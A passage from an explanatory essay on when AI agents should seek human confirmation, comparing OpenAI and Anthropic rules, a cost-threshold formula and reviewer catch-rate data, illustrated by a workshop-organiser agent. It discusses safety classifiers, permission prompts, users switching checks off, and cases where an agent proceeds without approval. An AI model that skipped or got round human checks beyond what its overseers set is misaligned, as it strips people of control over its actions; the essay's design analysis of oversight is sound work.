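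OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate a browser or desktop, is more specific. It sorts actions into three levels, and the workshop agent's steps seem to fit them as follows.

| What the agent must do | Examples in the guide | Workshop steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over to the user | The final step of changing a password, getting past a browser's security warning | None |
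| Ask immediately before acting | Deleting data, sending messages, submitting forms, confirming payments | Holding the room, buying the ticket, emailing the guests, deleting the sign-up list |
| Go ahead if the original request explicitly allowed it | Logging in to a site, uploading files, moving or renaming files | Renaming the file |

All the compensable steps are at the same level as deleting the only sign-up list. The agent has to ask before it holds a room it could release for free, and before it unsubscribes from a newsletter the user could rejoin in a minute. Uploading a file needs only advance permission, even though the recipient may keep a copy. The levels therefore follow outside effects and security more closely than reversibility.

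In its general advice, OpenAI tells developers to leave the decision to the user when an agent is about to buy something, transmit data, make a destructive change or do anything else that is "hard to reverse". It also recommends limiting the steps, time or cost of each run. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, about an earlier browsing agent, lists mistakes that are hard to reverse as one of the risks and confirmation prompts as one of the safeguards.

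Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Now, by default, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

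Both companies include irreversibility and outside effects in their rules, but only OpenAI explicitly limits cost. Neither has a separate category for actions that the agent can compensate for, so an action is not exempt from confirmation just because its effects are easy to repair.

A confirmation rule also works only if the agent asks when it should. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent trained to ask before it finalises an action that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. In tests, it asked in 91 per cent of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. For payments, changes to permissions and high-stakes messages, the figure was between 99.9 and 100 per cent. OpenAI now tells developers to enforce the rules in their own software instead of relying on the model alone. The software should stop a batch of actions before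 the first one that needs confirmation.

### Rules based on compensation and repair cost

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) makes compensation part of the rule. It places a layer of software between a company's agents and its systems, and this layer can intervene at seven points, from when a plan is formed to when the record is sealed. The commit is the last point at which it can stop an action without having to compensate for it.

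The software classifies each action as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and a non-compensable action needs explicit authorisation. That authorisation comes from a written policy, so the agent need not ask anyone at the time. If an organiser wrote in January that the agent may email guests, an email sent in June would satisfy the rule even if it gave the wrong date. The design also has a separate option to send a decision to a person.

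Tallam doesn't set a separate rule for partially compensable actions, although many everyday actions are of this kind. Buying the speaker's ticket is one example, since the refund is only partial.

A reversal budget handles such cases by limiting the repair cost. Canonaco and colleagues suggest asking a person when no guaranteed reversal fits the budget. With a budget of 60 euros, the agent could buy the ticket without asking, provided the refund is certain and the model leaves out the account balance.

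This rule doesn't account for how likely a mistake is. An agent could pick the speaker's flight at random without ever asking, as long as each return cost no more than 60 euros, but it would have to ask before every irreversible step, however minor, even when it was almost certain to be right.

### A threshold for asking

A better rule also takes into account the probability *p* that the proposed action is a mistake and the probability *q* that the reviewer would catch a mistake. Let *L* be the repair cost plus any lasting harm, and *c* the cost of asking.

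- **Expected cost without asking:** *p* × *L*
- **Expected cost with asking:** *c* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*

The agent should ask if the second figure is lower, which is the case when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance of choosing the wrong ticket, and returning it would cost 60 euros. Asking the organiser first would take 2 euros' worth of their time. If the organiser catches 80 per cent of mistakes, asking prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.40 euros, so the agent should ask. If the organiser is tired and catches only 30 per cent, asking prevents an expected loss of 0.90 euros, so the agent should buy the ticket without asking.

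If losing the only copy of the sign-up list would cost 5,000 euros and there is a 1 per cent chance that deleting it is a mistake, even a review by a tired organiser who catches 30 per cent of mistakes is worth 0.01 × 0.3 × 5,000 = 15 euros.

The table also includes the email to the guests, using the figures from the discussion of side-effect penalties. The chance of a wrong date is one in ten. A prompt correction costs 20 euros and the wasted fares come to 120 euros, so *L* is 140 euros.

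| Step | Expected harm, *p* × *L* | Prevented if the reviewer catches 80 per cent | Prevented if the reviewer catches 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | 3 euros | 2.40 euros | 0.90 euros |
| Email the guests | 14 euros | 11.20 euros | 4.20 euros |
| Delete the list | 50 euros | 40 euros | 15 euros |

Dividing both sides of the rule by *q* gives an approval threshold of *c* / *q*, and the agent must ask when the expected harm is above it. The threshold is 2.50 euros for the attentive organiser and about 6.70 for the tired one. Compensable actions can fall on either side of it. The agent must ask about the email in both cases, but about the ticket only if the organiser is attentive.

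The formula assumes that reviewers never reject a correct action. Suppose they wrongly reject 1 per cent of correct tickets, and each rejection costs 50 euros because the fare goes up. This adds 0.95 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.48 euros to the cost of asking, which is just enough that asking about the ticket is no longer worthwhile. The decisions about the email and the list do not change.

Someone also has to estimate the probabilities. A record of past purchases and returns would give a rough value for *p*. To estimate *q*, a developer could occasionally show reviewers a clearly wrong request, without carrying it out, and count how many approve it.

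### How well do people review requests?

Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

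The share of dangerous commands that the testers caught also fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change.

If a question still costs 2 euros, these rates imply an approval threshold of about 12 euros early in a session and 40 euros after 50 requests. The email to the guests, with an expected harm of 14 euros, would be worth asking about early on but not later. Deleting the list would be worth asking about at either time, but the review would prevent an expected loss of 8.50 euros early in the session and only 2.50 euros later. Besides the 2 euros, each unnecessary question makes the reviewer less likely to notice the next serious mistake.

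Records of actual use are consistent with this. Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of permission requests, which doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. But Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off. Requiring too many approvals can therefore lead users to stop the requests altogether. OpenAI similarly warns that repeatedly confirming trivial actions could teach users to confirm everything automatically.

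The 13.6 per cent figure may be too low for an office agent, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose and a shell command is harder to read than a request to tell 200 guests that the workshop is on 12 May. It may also be too high, because the commands in the study were clearly dangerous, while a wrong date looks much like the right one. Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it sells the product that replaces the human reviewers.

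Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with sessions that used the classifier, looking only at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm from 0, for a fully reversible local change, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Harm at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. Anthropic had not assigned users to the two modes at random, so some of this difference may come from the kind of work they did.

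Adding a person after the classifier would have helped very little in the controlled study. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those, so together they would have stopped 89.6 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the classifier alone. If the same rates applied to an action with a 1 per cent chance of error, asking a person after the classifier's check, at 2 euros a question, would be worthwhile only if the possible loss exceeded about 35,000 euros. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A person who receives only a few such requests may review them more carefully than the testers did.

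People seem to pay more attention to plans than to single actions. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. They may have rejected many of those plans because they preferred another approach, not because they found a mistake. Even so, the workshop agent could show the organiser one plan with the date, the room and the ticket price, and later ask only about the email and the list.

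OpenAI advises agents to do as much safe work as possible and ask immediately before the risky step, when the details are settled. The organiser can then check the finished email. But if the organiser objects to the whole idea, the agent has wasted its earlier work.

### Small actions that add up

An agent can follow the threshold correctly at every step and still cause a large loss. If the organiser catches 30 per cent of mistakes, the threshold is about 6.70 euros and the expected harm of buying one ticket is 3 euros, so the agent buys it without asking. If it buys 100 tickets for 100 speakers this way, the expected loss is 300 euros, and the agent never asks the organiser.

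The agent can partly solve this problem by asking about several purchases together. Three tickets have a combined expected harm of 9 euros, so one question about all three prevents an expected loss of 0.3 × 9 = 2.70 euros if the organiser checks each ticket as carefully as before. The question is then worth asking if it still costs about 2 euros. OpenAI allows an agent to group risky actions this way if they are imminent and well defined, but not to include unclear future steps.

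The agent can group only the actions it can predict. For the rest, it needs a shared budget. The software adds up the expected harm of everything the agent does without asking, and the agent must check with the organiser before any action that would take the total above a limit. With a limit of 30 euros, the agent could buy ten tickets before it had to ask. The organiser can then review those ten purchases as well as the next one, and may find a mistake that affects them all, such as the wrong travel date.

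Actions the organiser has approved should also count towards the total. An organiser who catches 30 per cent of mistakes lets 70 per cent through, so an approved ticket still adds 0.05 × 0.7 × 60 = 2.10 euros of expected harm.

The budget also has to cover every agent working on the job. Otherwise an agent could pass the purchases to five others, each with its own limit of 30 euros. OpenAI requires any agent that receives delegated work to operate under the same scope as the agent that delegated it. Zhang's *Agent libOS* arranges budgets in a hierarchy. These budgets limit what an agent can use but do not authorise any action, so having 20 euros left does not entitle an agent to spend them.

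A budget in euros can leave out other kinds of accumulated harm, such as guests losing patience with repeated corrections, so the software could separately count the messages sent to each guest. Losing the sign-up list should not be treated as an expense that can be charged to the shared budget, because savings on ticket fees would not bring the list back.

### Holding an action while somebody checks it

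The agent can make a question less urgent by delaying the commit. While an email waits in a queue, the agent can still undo a wrong date in it, rather than only compensate for the mistake. If the agent holds the email for an hour and tells the organiser when it will go out, the organiser can read the notice at a convenient time. Suppose the organiser notices half of all mistakes in that hour. The expected harm then falls from 14 euros to 7, and the agent can do other work in the meantime.

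Deletion can work the same way. The agent could move the sign-up list to an archive for 30 days, as OpenAI recommends for promotional emails, so that someone could very easily reverse a mistake during that time.

Some purchases are also cheaper to reverse for a limited time. In Canonaco and colleagues' shopping example, undoing an order costs at least 3 before the item ships and at least 12 afterwards, so a shop that held orders for an hour would give customers that hour to cancel at the lower cost. If the speaker's airline allowed free cancellation for 24 hours, the agent could buy the ticket at once to secure the fare and ask the organiser later the same day.

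The agent then needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers. After 24 hours, keeping the ticket has an expected cost of 3 euros, whereas cancelling it would very probably mean buying the same ticket again, so the agent can reasonably keep it. It should not send an email that contains a guest's medical details without an answer. In Tallam's design, the software can defer an action until a stated condition holds, such as the organiser confirming the date. If the deadline passes before then, the software decides again, and often pauses the action or refers it to a person.

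Circumstances can also change during a delay. The organiser might approve the email at two o'clock, and the venue might move the workshop to another room before the email goes out at three. Zhang's system checks again at the moment of sending. For certain sensitive data, it ties a person's permission to the exact content and recipient and lets the agent use that permission only once. If the agent edited the email after approval, it would have to ask again.

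### Does a repair need its own approval?

A compensating action, such as returning a ticket or sending a correction, can itself be a mistake. Under Tallam's rule, a policy that authorises an action under some condition also authorises its compensation if the condition later fails. OpenAI's list of actions that need confirmation makes no exception for compensation. An agent that followed the list literally would have to ask before sending a correction or confirming a refund, unless it had already asked about that step when it asked about the original action.

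Automatic authorisation makes sense when a repair is urgent. Suppose the agent is 95 per cent sure that it has sent the guests the wrong date, and every hour two more guests buy 40-euro train tickets for that day. If the organiser takes an hour to answer, the delay costs an expected 0.95 × 80 = 76 euros, and asking costs another 2. A mistaken correction might cost 1,200 euros if nobody put it right, so an organiser who catches 80 per cent of mistakes would prevent an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × 1,200 = 48 euros. Asking would cost an expected 78 euros to save 48, so the agent should send the correction without waiting.

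Returning the ticket is usually less urgent. There might be a 5 per cent chance that the speaker still needs it, and a mistaken return would lose 60 euros and force the agent to buy another ticket. The calculation is the same as for the purchase, so it is worth asking an attentive organiser.

An agent can ask for approval of an action and its repair together, so that it doesn't have to ask again before making the repair. For example, it might ask an organiser to approve buying a speaker's 400-euro plane ticket and, if the speaker cancels, returning it at a loss of 60 euros. The organiser then knows what a cancellation would cost before agreeing to the purchase. The approval should state when the agent may return the ticket and the most that the return may cost. If the airline raises its fee above that limit, say to 150 euros, the agent should ask again.

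Limits on the original task can also block a repair. If the agent has spent its entire $4,000 travel budget, it cannot pay a cancellation fee. OpenAI does not let an agent exceed its scope, even when that seems to be in the user's interest, so the budget should include a reserve for compensations.

The same applies to time limits. Every scope must have one, and when it expires, the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope. If the limit expires after the agent has booked a hotel but before it finds a flight, the agent can't cancel the hotel. OpenAI partly addresses this by advising agents to prepare for a sudden shutdown before they take irreversible steps. For instance, an agent can record what it has done and how to reverse it, so that a person can finish the repair.

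### When the approver does not bear the harm

The formula gives a different answer if *L* includes only the user's own losses. A wrong date costs the organiser 20 euros in staff time, so an attentive review would prevent an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.60 euros, which is less than the cost of asking. Including the guests' 120 euros raises the prevented loss to 11.20 euros. An agent that counts only its user's losses would send the email unchecked, and the guests would bear most of the expected loss.

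Including the guests' losses makes the agent ask, but it doesn't make the organiser read carefully. An organiser who bears a seventh of the loss has less reason to check the date, so *q* may be lower as well. The organiser could agree in advance to refund the guests' fares from the workshop's budget, and would then bear the full 140 euros.

An organiser may also lack the information to judge the harm. OpenAI requires an agent asking to share sensitive data to state which data it will share, who will receive it and why. The organiser would then know that an email to 200 people contains one guest's medical details, but still could not say how much sharing those details would hurt that guest.

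Developers forbid some actions even when the user approves them. OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent to refuse transfers between financial accounts and other high-stakes financial tasks, and it refused in 89 per cent of tests. In Claude Code's new default mode, the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to send them must leave that mode or run the command personally. These bans protect outsiders only if the action that would harm them is one of those forbidden.

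The agent could instead ask the person who would bear the harm. Asking all 200 guests about the workshop email would cost about 400 euros at 2 euros each, far more than the 14 euros of expected harm. Asking one guest about their own medical details costs 2 euros, and only the guest knows what the loss of privacy would mean. OpenAI's guidance treats messages from third parties as untrusted, so even if the guest agreed, the agent would also need the organiser's permission to send the details. It could still treat the guest's refusal as a reason to stop.
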